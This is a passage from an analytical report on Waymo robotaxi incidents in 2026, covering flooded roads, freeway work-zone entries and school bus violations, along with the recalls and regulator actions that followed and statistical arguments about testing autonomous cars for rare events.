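People rely on less exact cues. A kerb is usually about 15 centimetres high, so if water covers it, the water beside it is at least that deep. Water up to the wheel hubs of a passing car is roughly 30 to 35 centimetres deep. Drifting branches show a current. An underpass or a creek crossing may be flooded in any heavy rain, and several drivers turning round are a good reason to do the same. Each cue is easy to see, but using it takes everyday knowledge of kerbs, wheels, rivers or other drivers. The cues can also mislead. For example, a pickup truck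 may get through water that would float a small car.

### When a car starts to float

A rough calculation shows how little water is dangerous. Waymo's San Antonio service used the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric car about 4.7 metres long and 1.9 metres wide. It weighs a little over 2,100 kg, or an estimated 2,200 kg with the added sensors. Its underside, excluding the wheel arches, is about 8 square metres and can be taken as 17 centimetres above the road.

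Once the water reaches the underside, every further 10 centimetres displaces 0.8 cubic metres and so supports 800 kg of the car. The car floats when the water supports its whole weight, at a depth of

0.17 + 2,200 / (1,000 × 8) = 0.445 metres

or about 18 inches. A current can move it well before that, because the tyres grip only with the weight that still rests on them. If the coefficient of friction is 0.3, the car starts to slide sideways when

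500 × A × v² > 0.3 × 9.8 × M

where A is the area of the car's side below the waterline in square metres, v is the speed of the current in metres per second, and M is the mass in kilograms that the water does not support.

| Water depth | Share of the weight that the water supports | Current that moves the car |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 47% | 3.3 m/s (7.5 mph) |
| 35 cm | 65% | 2.3 m/s (5 mph) |
| 40 cm | 84% | 1.4 m/s (3 mph) |
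| 45 cm | All of it | Any current |

The calculation treats the body as a sealed box with a flat bottom. The real car would float in slightly deeper water, because its underside slopes up at both ends and water gets into the gaps. But the formula leaves out the push of the current on the wheels, so a weaker current than the table gives might be enough to move the car. In either case, the difference in water depth between a car that holds the road and one that drifts away is about the width of a hand.

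The US National Weather Service warns that 12 inches (30 centimetres) of rushing water can carry away most cars and 2 feet (61 centimetres) can carry away SUVs and trucks. By a buoyancy estimate, an I-Pace in 12 inches of water would stay in place unless the current was fast. A small 1,300 kg petrol car whose 7-square-metre underside sits 14 centimetres above the road would float in 33 centimetres of water. The warning is thus about right for light cars and somewhat cautious for heavy electric ones. The service advises drivers to turn round, without specifying a depth, because they can't measure the water from their seats.

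Slowing down, as the San Antonio car did, does not change the numbers in the table. It gives the software more time to gather evidence about the depth, but that helps only if the car is still prepared to stop.

### A recall that restricted where the cars drive

On April 24, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

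The company had put an interim remedy in place on the day of the incident. It narrowed the cars' operational design domain but did not change how the software decides whether to drive into water. Weather controls now keep the cars off higher-speed roads when flooding is more likely, and map changes exclude certain places. The Washington Times (2026) described the recall as providing software updates, which is true only in a broad sense.

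NHTSA did not regard this as a complete answer. In its May 11 letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency notes that the company had not supplied a remedy and requires an amended report describing one. Waymo said it was working on "additional software safeguards", according to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026). It is unclear whether Waymo has since issued a final remedy.

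Restricting the domain is a good first response. Waymo could do it within hours, without retraining a model or working out how to measure depth, and it keeps cars away from water they might misjudge. A new driving rule needs testing first, because it might make cars brake for every puddle.

The drawback is that riders lose service. San Antonio riders had been able to use Waymo only since February, and on May 22 the service there was still paused, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). The cars had resumed driving in the city, but without customers. A taxi company can absorb a month's pause in one new market, but such a pause would be much harder on a city that depended on robotaxis.

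The restriction also works only as well as the company's forecast of where and when roads will flood. That forecast failed in Atlanta exactly one month after the San Antonio incident.

### Three stops on one ride in Atlanta

On May 20, a sudden storm flooded parts of Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory. An empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo said it had to recover only this car and that the flooding had temporarily held up "a handful" of others, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The company suspended its service in the city.

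Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was in one of the cars that Waymo didn't have to tow. Her usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours that day, and she said the car got stuck three times.

The first time, the car drove into a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety. Like the Cruise car's pullover, the manoeuvre was meant to reduce the risk but added to it. Knudsen said a customer service agent had to reverse the car out manually. Waymo says its remote staff only advise its cars. If so, the agent may have suggested a path for the car to follow rather than driving it.

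About 15 minutes later, the car entered a flooded road at normal speed. It jerked and stood still for 5 to 10 minutes before getting out by itself. The car in San Antonio had slowed down, so this looks more like a failure to detect the water or to recognise it as deep. However, a passenger's impression of speed is weak evidence.

The third time, the road under a bridge was flooded. Other cars were passing easily in the left lane, where the water was shallower, but the Waymo took the right lane and got stuck. The most obvious choice for a human driver would probably have been to follow the cars that were getting through. The sensors can track those cars far better than they can measure depth, so the software had the evidence but either didn't use it or gave it too little weight.

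None of this fits the recall's description very well. The recall concerns higher-speed roads, not church car parks, and the defect Waymo reported is that cars slow down without stopping. Waymo told the newspaper that its flood measures from the recall were in place and that weather service alerts were only one of the inputs it used. The other inputs did not keep the cars off the streets in time either. The company did not answer a question about floods that no weather forecast would predict, such as one from a burst water main.

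Waymo resumed service in Atlanta the following week. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer quoted in AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026), called this premature and argued that Waymo should have to prove it can handle ordinary road conditions, as applicants for a driving licence must. Driving tests do not include floods, which weakens the comparison. Examiners assume that a person who can drive in traffic also knows that deep water is dangerous. Witherite's other demand, that companies demonstrate safe performance in bad weather before they put cars into service, is harder to dismiss because nobody can make the same assumption about software.

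### Oak Street

By November, some of Waymo's cars were making the opposite error. On November 18, 2026, a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco, and water spouted from the manholes. At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo car stopped in front of the spouting water. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that the car was blocking one of the few lanes still passable. Julia Daniel, who filmed the car, said its lane was the shallowest of the flooded ones. Several other Waymo cars had apparently stalled on the same street.

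Across the city, a passenger named Edward Frazer had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half. His car had pulled over more than ten times at flooded streets, and he could no longer reach the company's support line. He guessed that too many people were calling at once. If so, it was the same problem as during the December blackout.

Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced the number of cars on the road. It suspended its Bay Area service around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), which also lists a disabled car at another flooded junction.

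Nothing published about Oak Street shows why the Waymo car stopped there. Waymo may have made its cars more cautious after San Antonio and Atlanta, since it said in May that it would improve their ability to detect and avoid flash floods. Another possibility is that the software mistook the jet of water from a manhole for an obstacle and waited for it to move, because such a jet reflects laser light much as a solid object does.

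A flood rule involves the same kind of trade-off as the Cruise car's decision to move after its collision. Driving on makes sense only if p × H < S, where p is now the probability that the water is too deep, H is the harm of entering water that deep, and S is the harm of stopping.

On the San Antonio road, p was high enough for the software to flag it, and H was the loss of the car and potentially of anyone inside it. On Oak Street, p was probably low in that lane, while S grew with every vehicle in the queue.

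The company can make its cars enter water more or less readily, but reducing one error increases the other. Suppose 15 centimetres of water is harmless and 45 centimetres floats the car. The software estimates the depth with normally distributed error, and the car enters if the estimate is below some limit.

| Typical error in the estimate | Limit for entering | Chance of entering 45 cm of water | Chance of refusing 15 cm of water |
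|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 30 cm | 16% | 16% |
| 15 cm | 15 cm | 2% | 50% |
| 5 cm | 30 cm | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the poor depth estimate, lowering the limit from 30 to 15 centimetres prevents most dangerous entries but also makes the car stop at half the harmless puddles. In a storm that floods hundreds of streets, the result would resemble Frazer's ride. A better estimate reduces both errors. It could come from sensors, the height map, the wheels of other cars, or a driving model trained on real or simulated floods.

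The inequality also shows why it helps to have another way out. S is large when the car's only alternative to entering the water is to stand in the lane. If the car can turn into a side street or reverse, avoiding the water adds only a few minutes' detour, so the car can be cautious even with a poor estimate of the depth. The Waymo on Oak Street was at an intersection, though the traffic may have left it no room to turn. Stopping in front of the water was defensible, but staying in a lane that everyone else needed was the worse mistake, and it was a failure at the recover step.

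### Human drivers in floodwater

Human drivers often make the San Antonio mistake too. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, more than half of all flood-related drownings occur when someone drives into hazardous floodwater. The weather service has campaigned for years against driving into floodwater. Most drivers presumably know that the water on a flooded road can be deeper than it looks, but some drive in anyway because they are in a hurry, know the road or have just watched another car get through. In these cases too, the driver has often seen the water and fails at the decide step.

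The storms that stopped Waymo's cars also caught human drivers. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the same downpour submerged multiple vehicles on the Downtown Connector, a major motorway. In San Francisco, about 15 minutes after Daniel's video from Oak Street, firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater on the other side of the city. These incidents don't show whether human drivers or robotaxis were caught at a higher rate, since far more human drivers were out in both storms.

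A fair comparison requires knowing how often people drive into impassable water, but the statistics mostly leave out those who climb out unhurt and call a tow truck. If, hypothetically, Waymo's cars drove into such water ten times in a year in which they covered 200 million miles, that would be once every 20 million miles. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so at the same rate they would do it about 165,000 times a year. The true number for human drivers could be higher or lower. Waymo's rate would also be lower if its cars sat out storms. Sitting out storms is a real safety advantage, but it is little evidence of how well the cars handle water.

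Robotaxis look worse than human drivers at getting through a flood. People usually manage it by watching the cars ahead and picking the shallow lane. Knudsen's car failed to do this, and the car on Oak Street prevented others from doing it. Robotaxis look better when a flood is forecast, because their operator can take them all off the road at once. Five days after the Oak Street incident, with more storms and unusually high tides expected, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before the rain arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). San Francisco's officials could only ask human drivers to avoid nonessential travel.

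## Freeway work zones and school buses: incidents that recurred after repairs

In 2026 Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving three times, each time after some of them had driven into closed lanes or ramps. Its cars also kept passing stopped school buses after a software update that should have prevented it. Waymo had issued a recall for each problem, so these two cases test whether fixing the cause of one set of incidents prevents the next.

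### Signs, cones and an empty lane

Waymo began offering freeway rides to some customers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on November 12, 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Its problems with work zones became known five months later.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
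| April 11 and 19 | Cars drive past ramp-closure signs into work zones in Phoenix, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it learns of closures and responds to them |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, decides on a recall on June 8 and updates the software from June 16 to 29 |
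| November 5 and 6 | Three cars enter a closure on Highway 101, and the next day another tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |

Waymo described the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covered all 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems that could use freeways without a driver. The Phoenix closures had been planned, so Waymo could have known about them before the cars set out. Its first response, which relied partly on better information about closures, lasted four weeks.

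In the Bay Area, the cars crossed a line of cones. US guidance for a 65 mph road allows about 20 metres between cones where a lane tapers off, and twice that spacing further along. A car fits easily through these gaps, so the cones, like police tape, close the lane only if drivers know what they mean.

Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. The first is an error at the decide step and the second at the identify step. The two errors can reinforce each other. When a lane closes, traffic merges into the remaining lanes, and a car hemmed in by trucks has an empty lane beside it. If the software has not clearly identified the closure, it can rate moving into that lane as the safest way to keep its distance from the trucks.

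One passenger's account fits this explanation. Elliot Slade said his car "started freaking out" near where the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post in which Slade wrote that the car went through the cones, swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. His account may be imprecise because he was frightened, and the filing does not identify the hazards that the cars were avoiding.

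The June software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. That last measure belongs to the recover step, and including it was realistic because the other changes may not keep every car out.

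Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on June 25, but not in the Bay Area. Barmann reported on July 30 that they would be back on freeways there within days.

### Burlingame and the traffic break

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, attributes the recall Waymo filed later that month to 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban* (2026), from the news aggregator AiSeek, reports eight work-zone incidents between October 1 and November 6, and says that on November 6 Waymo released another update to prevent such entries.

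The incident on Interstate 280 that day involved a traffic break rather than cones. In a traffic break, a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, for instance so that a crew can clear debris ahead. The Waymo tried to pass the California Highway Patrol vehicles doing this, and a video shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down. Drivers who have never seen a traffic break usually work out that they should stay behind, because the police would have no other reason to drive like that. Software that looks only for free space might find some each time the patrol car swings to the other side, but Waymo has not explained its car's behavior.

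The June recall had included a better response to emergency vehicles, but according to Waymo's filing, the improvement applies only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. It may not have applied on an open freeway.

### California's ban

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permits on November 11, and the decision became public on November 17. The restriction applies to carrying passengers and testing without a driver, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman calls Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people and equipment were at work, even after the restrictions and repairs that followed May 18. The traffic break also contributed to the decision.

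Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that its cars hit nothing there. Potter reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Although the order applies only in California, Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It said it wanted to evaluate its performance and would keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

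The lack of collisions is weaker evidence than it sounds. If none of the 11 entries in Hale's report were among the 13 in the spring, the total is 24. Even if each entry had a 12% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 24 did. Workers behind cones also have less protection than other road users, because they do not expect traffic there.

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem also seen at emergency scenes on city streets. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of cars at 4,488, Waymo's entire driverless fleet. Hale reported on November 28 that Waymo had repaired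 one defect but had no final remedy for the closed-lane defect and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo does not appear to have resumed freeway rides by early December.

Waymo must show the California DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to the state's freeways. The DMV has set no timetable, and the published accounts don't include a failure rate that it would accept.

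### A car that got out of the bus's way

A school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out is one of the clearest signals in American traffic. Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars violating that signal, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations.

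Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. These features caused no known problems of this kind until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

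Where the software classified the car as blocking the school bus, the error began at the predict step. The flashing lights and stop arm mean that the bus driver intends to stay stopped, so nobody can be holding the bus up. The decide step then turned the error into a traffic violation by ranking courtesy to the bus above the safety of the children getting off it.

In the first known case, on September 22, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past its extended stop arm. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The company installed a fix between November 5 and 17, outside its normal release schedule, and filed a recall covering 3,067 systems on December 10. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, the last on November 14, and no collisions.

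On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the update. The NTSB is separately investigating cars passing school buses, according to Quartz (2026).

### What a majority after the fix can mean

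NHTSA found that most of the incidents it counted came after the correction, but whether this means the correction failed depends on how long NHTSA kept counting. The fault had existed for only about eight weeks before the correction was complete. If NHTSA counted for much longer afterwards, most of the incidents could fall after the correction even if they had become much rarer. NHTSA referred to "a large number of reported incidents", and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is not public.

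The estimate below is the largest improvement that would fit NHTSA's finding. It assumes that incidents occur only in weeks when schools are open and that the count begins on September 22, 2025, and it allows for typical holidays.

| End of NHTSA's count | School weeks after the fix | Largest possible fall in the weekly rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of January 2026 | 8 | None |
| End of March 2026 | 15 | 47% |
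| November 6, 2026 | 36 | 78% |

Because the fleet grew, incidents per mile may have fallen somewhat more than these figures show, but none of the faults has gone away.

Bot Mutiny also reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. Citations are a poor measure of how often cars pass buses, because someone has to record the event and an authority has to act on it. Schools were also closed for much of that time. If citations do roughly track incidents, Waymo's reply suggests that its current software works better, but the later incidents must have been concentrated between mid-November and March. In that case, the second row of the table applies, and the correction of November 2025 removed less than half of the problem.

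### Too narrow a repair

A repair can fix one fault and leave others that cause the same behaviour. Waymo's account suggests that this happened with the school buses. Its engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of its cars passing stopped buses. An increase implies that the cars had sometimes done so before the fault existed, so fixing it would return the rate to its earlier level, not to zero.

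The freeway incidents support the same conclusion because they came in groups, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three near Burlingame. If 20 Waymo cars passed the Burlingame closure, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of entering it, the chance of three or more entering would be about one in a million. It is far more likely that the software handles most closures well but often fails at a few layouts. This also counts against Waymo's description of the incidents as largely isolated, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place.

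Like emergency scenes, work zones are common but vary in their details, such as a missing cone, a sign turned the wrong way, or a crew that is still setting up. A repair based on the closures that misled cars in the spring can therefore work on those and fail on the next layout. Human drivers manage because they understand what the cones are for. It is unclear whether the June software learned anything that general or only became better at recognising certain arrangements.

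When several cars entered the same closure, Waymo could have kept the rest of the fleet away after the first, provided that someone noticed in time. The June filing does not give the intervals between cars, so it is impossible to tell whether there was time to keep the seventh car out.

### Goals that compete

In both recalls, the car gave up one sensible goal for another. In one, it left the correct lane to avoid a hazard, and in the other, it left its place behind a bus to stop being an obstacle. Each time, Waymo's remedy changed which goal took priority.

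Such a remedy resolves one conflict at a time, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of goals. A planner with 20 goals has 190 pairs that could conflict. Most never do, but engineers cannot easily tell in advance which ones will. The courtesy towards buses and the duty to stop for them had caused no known trouble together until a change to the prediction method brought them into conflict. A later release could undo a good repair in the same way, even if no one changed the repaired part.

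Human drivers also balance competing goals, but they know what each one is for. They let a bus pass because it has somewhere to go, and that reason no longer applies while children are getting off. A fixed ranking of goals omits these reasons. A rule against ever crossing a line of cones would also be wrong, since a driver should cross it if a truck is about to hit the car and the space behind the cones is empty.

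This explanation is well documented for the original school bus fault. It is less certain for the freeways, because Waymo's "and/or" wording doesn't show how many cars recognised the work zone and entered it anyway. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published a cause for the incidents after the repairs.

### More driving and more reports

The number of incidents can also rise while the cars are improving. The number that become known is roughly

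N = M × c × p × s

where M is the number of miles driven on freeways, c is the number of closures the cars meet per mile, p is the chance that a car enters a closure it meets, and s is the share of entries that anyone discovers. Software can lower p, but N still rises if the other factors grow faster. If Waymo's cars drove five times as many freeway miles, a repair that prevented three quarters of the entries would still leave 25% more of them than before.

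Fleet growth alone probably does not explain the autumn incidents. The June recall covered 3,871 cars, and the entire driverless fleet in November had 4,488, 16% more. Freeway mileage per car may have grown much more, because Waymo introduced freeway rides gradually and offered them in five areas by November. The number of closures also varies with the season.

The counts are too small to show a trend. Waymo's filing lists 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and AiSeek's figure is eight in the 37 days to November 6. Even if the June repair had changed nothing and the cars met as many closures in both periods, chance would produce a drop at least this large about one time in five. Because some incidents came in groups, chance differences could be even larger. Waymo had also restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, so the rate per mile then was higher than the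 raw count suggests.

Reporting has probably increased too. After a recall, engineers, journalists and school districts look harder for the same behaviour, and passengers post videos of it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces rules that require broader reporting of data. Closer attention might explain why NHTSA found more school bus cases after November 2025, but not why a repaired car still passed a bus, because it only reveals incidents that would have happened anyway.

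### The rates that would separate the explanations

Growth in mileage or in reporting would increase the number of known incidents even if p did not rise. Testing these explanations would require Waymo to publish, for each software version, how many closures its cars met and how many they entered. For school buses, the equivalent figure is the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters with a bus with its lights flashing. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass buses improperly, so the company has at least considered comparing such rates, but the recall filing does not give the figures.

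Comparing entry rates across different kinds of closure would also show whether the repairs were too narrow. If the June software lowered the rate at closures marked like those of April and May but not at others, the repair worked but was too narrow. If the rate fell for every kind of closure, the autumn incidents were more likely the remaining cases of a problem that was becoming less common. Waymo could test for competing goals by comparing how often cars entered closures with and without another hazard nearby. A much higher rate near merging trucks would mean that the priorities were still wrong, while similar rates would point to poor recognition of closures.

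Calculating an incident rate requires a count of all the work zones and school buses that Waymo's cars encountered. A car that fails to recognise a work zone will not record that it met one, so searching Waymo's logs for recognised zones would miss the cases that matter most. Waymo could instead compare the recorded positions of its cars with road authorities' lists of when and where they planned closures, and with school districts' lists of bus routes and stops.

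Showing that a repair has worked also takes many encounters. If p was one in a thousand before the repair, and Waymo wanted to show with 95% confidence that it was now below one in ten thousand, its cars would have to pass about 30,000 closures without entering any. If 100 test cars each passed five closures a night, that would take 60 nights. In June, Waymo returned to freeways nine days after it began the software update, so it must have relied largely on other evidence, such as simulation or tests on a closed course.

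Waymo can use the pause to collect the missing evidence, because the specialists in its test cars can brake or steer before a car reaches the workers. Each intervention would count as an entry that the software would have made. A few unusual layouts seem to cause most of the entries, so the number of different closures tested matters more than the number of passes. For example, 30,000 passes through the same 50 work zones would mostly show that the cars can handle those 50 zones.

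## More driving data and simulated rare events

One way to prepare Waymo's cars for unfamiliar freeway closures is to train the software on many more closure layouts and more examples of other rare situations.

The argument for more driving data is that a large fleet regularly meets situations most people never see. Waymo writes on its safety hub that its cars have the experience of hundreds of human lifetimes, counting both road and simulated miles. The road miles alone support that claim, since by June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, or about 450 lifetimes at 600,000 miles each. A software update can pass one car's experience to the whole fleet, whereas other drivers gain nothing when a person learns from a near miss. Simulation can then turn a single event into thousands of variations.

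### From a surprise to a new model

A company can learn from logged events like the one in Phoenix, where two Waymo cars hit a pickup that was being towed backwards. The software predicted a path for the pickup, and seconds later the log also contained the path it actually took. A computer can find such surprises without human help by looking for large gaps between the predicted and actual paths. Engineers then search older drives for similar scenes, such as vehicles that point one way and travel another.

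Next the engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator and vary it. Ten towing angles, ten speeds and five combinations of light and weather make 500 scenes. They add these to the training data and retrain the model. They then test the new version on towed vehicles that were not in the training data. They also rerun all the old tests, because a model that has learned to avoid towed pickups might start braking for parked ones. If the new version passes, the company releases it and repeats the process when another unexpected situation comes up.

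Koopman (2018) sketched a similar loop in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that uses a fleet's data to both test and retrain a vision network. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that an industry standard, ISO 21448, also calls for repeatedly finding events that expose a system's weaknesses and fixing them.

This loop is better at finding mistakes in predicting movement than mistakes about what a scene means. The pickup produced a large prediction error, but a car that drives through police tape may predict everyone's movements correctly and log nothing unusual, so someone has to report the mistake.

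Retraining can also fail. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that bad behaviour is hard to remove from a network trained as a whole, because engineers can't easily tell which examples would change it. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) also describe a limit of testing called the "pesticide paradox", in which software that passes a fixed set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

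### What miles without an event prove

Some events have never appeared in the log. If an event occurs r times per mile on average, the chance of driving n miles without meeting it is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without the event, one can therefore be 95% confident that its rate per mile is below

3 / n

By the rule of three, an event that Waymo's cars had not encountered in 271 million miles could still occur as often as once every 90 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter would encounter it about twice a year.

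In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a policy research institute, used the same reasoning in a well-known estimate of how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven.

| Claim about the death rate, at 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million |
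| Known to within 20% | 8.8 billion |
| Lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion |

The last figure allows a one-in-five chance of missing the improvement. At its current pace, Waymo would need more than 50 years to drive that far. But the figure is high mainly because a 20% improvement is hard to distinguish from chance. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths than the 2013 rate, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show they were safer. Waymo could reach that total around the end of 2027.

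Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher on software reliability, points out that these calculations assume that the cars and their use stay the same (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Every software update breaks that assumption to some extent. In the same mailing-list discussion, Strigini also argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the evidence a developer already has, since nobody would put a car on the road without any. Counting that earlier evidence lowers the mileage needed, but only if the evidence is sound.

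### Estimating what the log has missed

The rule of three applies to a particular event that someone has thought of. To estimate how often something entirely new will turn up, engineers can use a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. If a log contains n events, and f₁ of them belong to kinds that appear only once, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly

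f₁ / n

If we remove an event from the log, the rest of the log will contain another of the same kind unless that kind appeared only once. So f₁ / n is the share of logged events that would have been new to someone who knew all the others.

Suppose a company has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 1,700 of them are of kinds that appear only once in the log. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about 17%. If the fleet meets 5,000 unusual events a quarter, it will initially meet around 850 a quarter of kinds the engineers have never seen.

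How fast that number falls depends on the shape of the tail. The table compares two invented tails. One has 1,000 equally common kinds. The other has infinitely many, and the frequency of the kth most common kind is proportional to 1/k^1.25, so the tenth most common kind is about 18 times rarer than the most common.

| Events logged | Chance that the next is new: 1,000 equal kinds | Chance that the next is new: endless tail |
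|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 17% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | 11% |

After 1,000 events, the endless tail looks like the easier problem. By 10,000, the company has seen practically all of the 1,000 equally common kinds, but about one event in six from the endless tail is still new. Reducing that share to 1% would require a log about 1.5 million times as long.

The estimate is fairly precise for a log this size if the events are independent. According to a bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the true share has less than a 2% chance of being more than two percentage points above its expected value. But real surprises often come in groups, since a single storm can flood dozens of streets.

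A greater difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind of situation. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out that a database can achieve perfect coverage if its only categories are driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving into classes. In one version, the first 59,000 or so segments covered 97% of the possible classes, but the researchers had listed those classes in advance. A method in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) estimates how much data it takes to see every type at least once, but it also requires knowing the number of types.

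Sorting events into finer categories leaves more categories with few or no examples. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) demonstrated this with data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 categories, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raised the number to 78. With still finer categories, about 95% of the probability lay in categories with fewer than five examples. The paper did not test driving data, but the same problem arises there. A pickup towed at an angle and a trailer that has swung out of line could count as one kind of event or two. For a company that wants to know how many repairs lie ahead, the most useful definition treats two events as the same kind if one repair fixes both.

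### The heavy-tail argument

Koopman's 2018 slides illustrate how the benefit of more test driving depends on the number of kinds of rare surprise. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and its developer drives it a billion miles and fixes every problem found. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, the developer sees each about ten times and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, the developer sees only 1% of them. Fixing those increases the distance between dangerous surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

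In both cases, the developer logs about 1,000 surprises and the car looks equally safe at the start. The Good-Turing estimate differs between the two cases because hardly any surprises in the first log are of a kind that appears only once, while about 99% of those in the second are.

The tail may be so long because familiar things can combine into new situations. Koopman gives the example of a person standing with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. Any large dataset contains people, poles and stop signs, but the correct response depends on how they are combined.

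One reply is that learning generalises. Koopman's calculation assumes that each repair fixes only the kind of surprise that prompted it. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds fall into groups of g related kinds, and that one repair fixes a whole group. After a billion miles, the average distance between surprises in miles is then

1 million × e^(g/100)

| Kinds fixed by one repair | Miles between surprises after a billion miles |
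|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | 22 billion |

The argument therefore depends heavily on how many other situations each fix covers. Koopman conceded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from observed events to whole classes would help, but doubted that it would be enough. The school bus and freeway fixes suggest that some do not even cover every case of the problem they were meant to solve. Everyday knowledge, such as how towing works, applies to a much wider range of situations.

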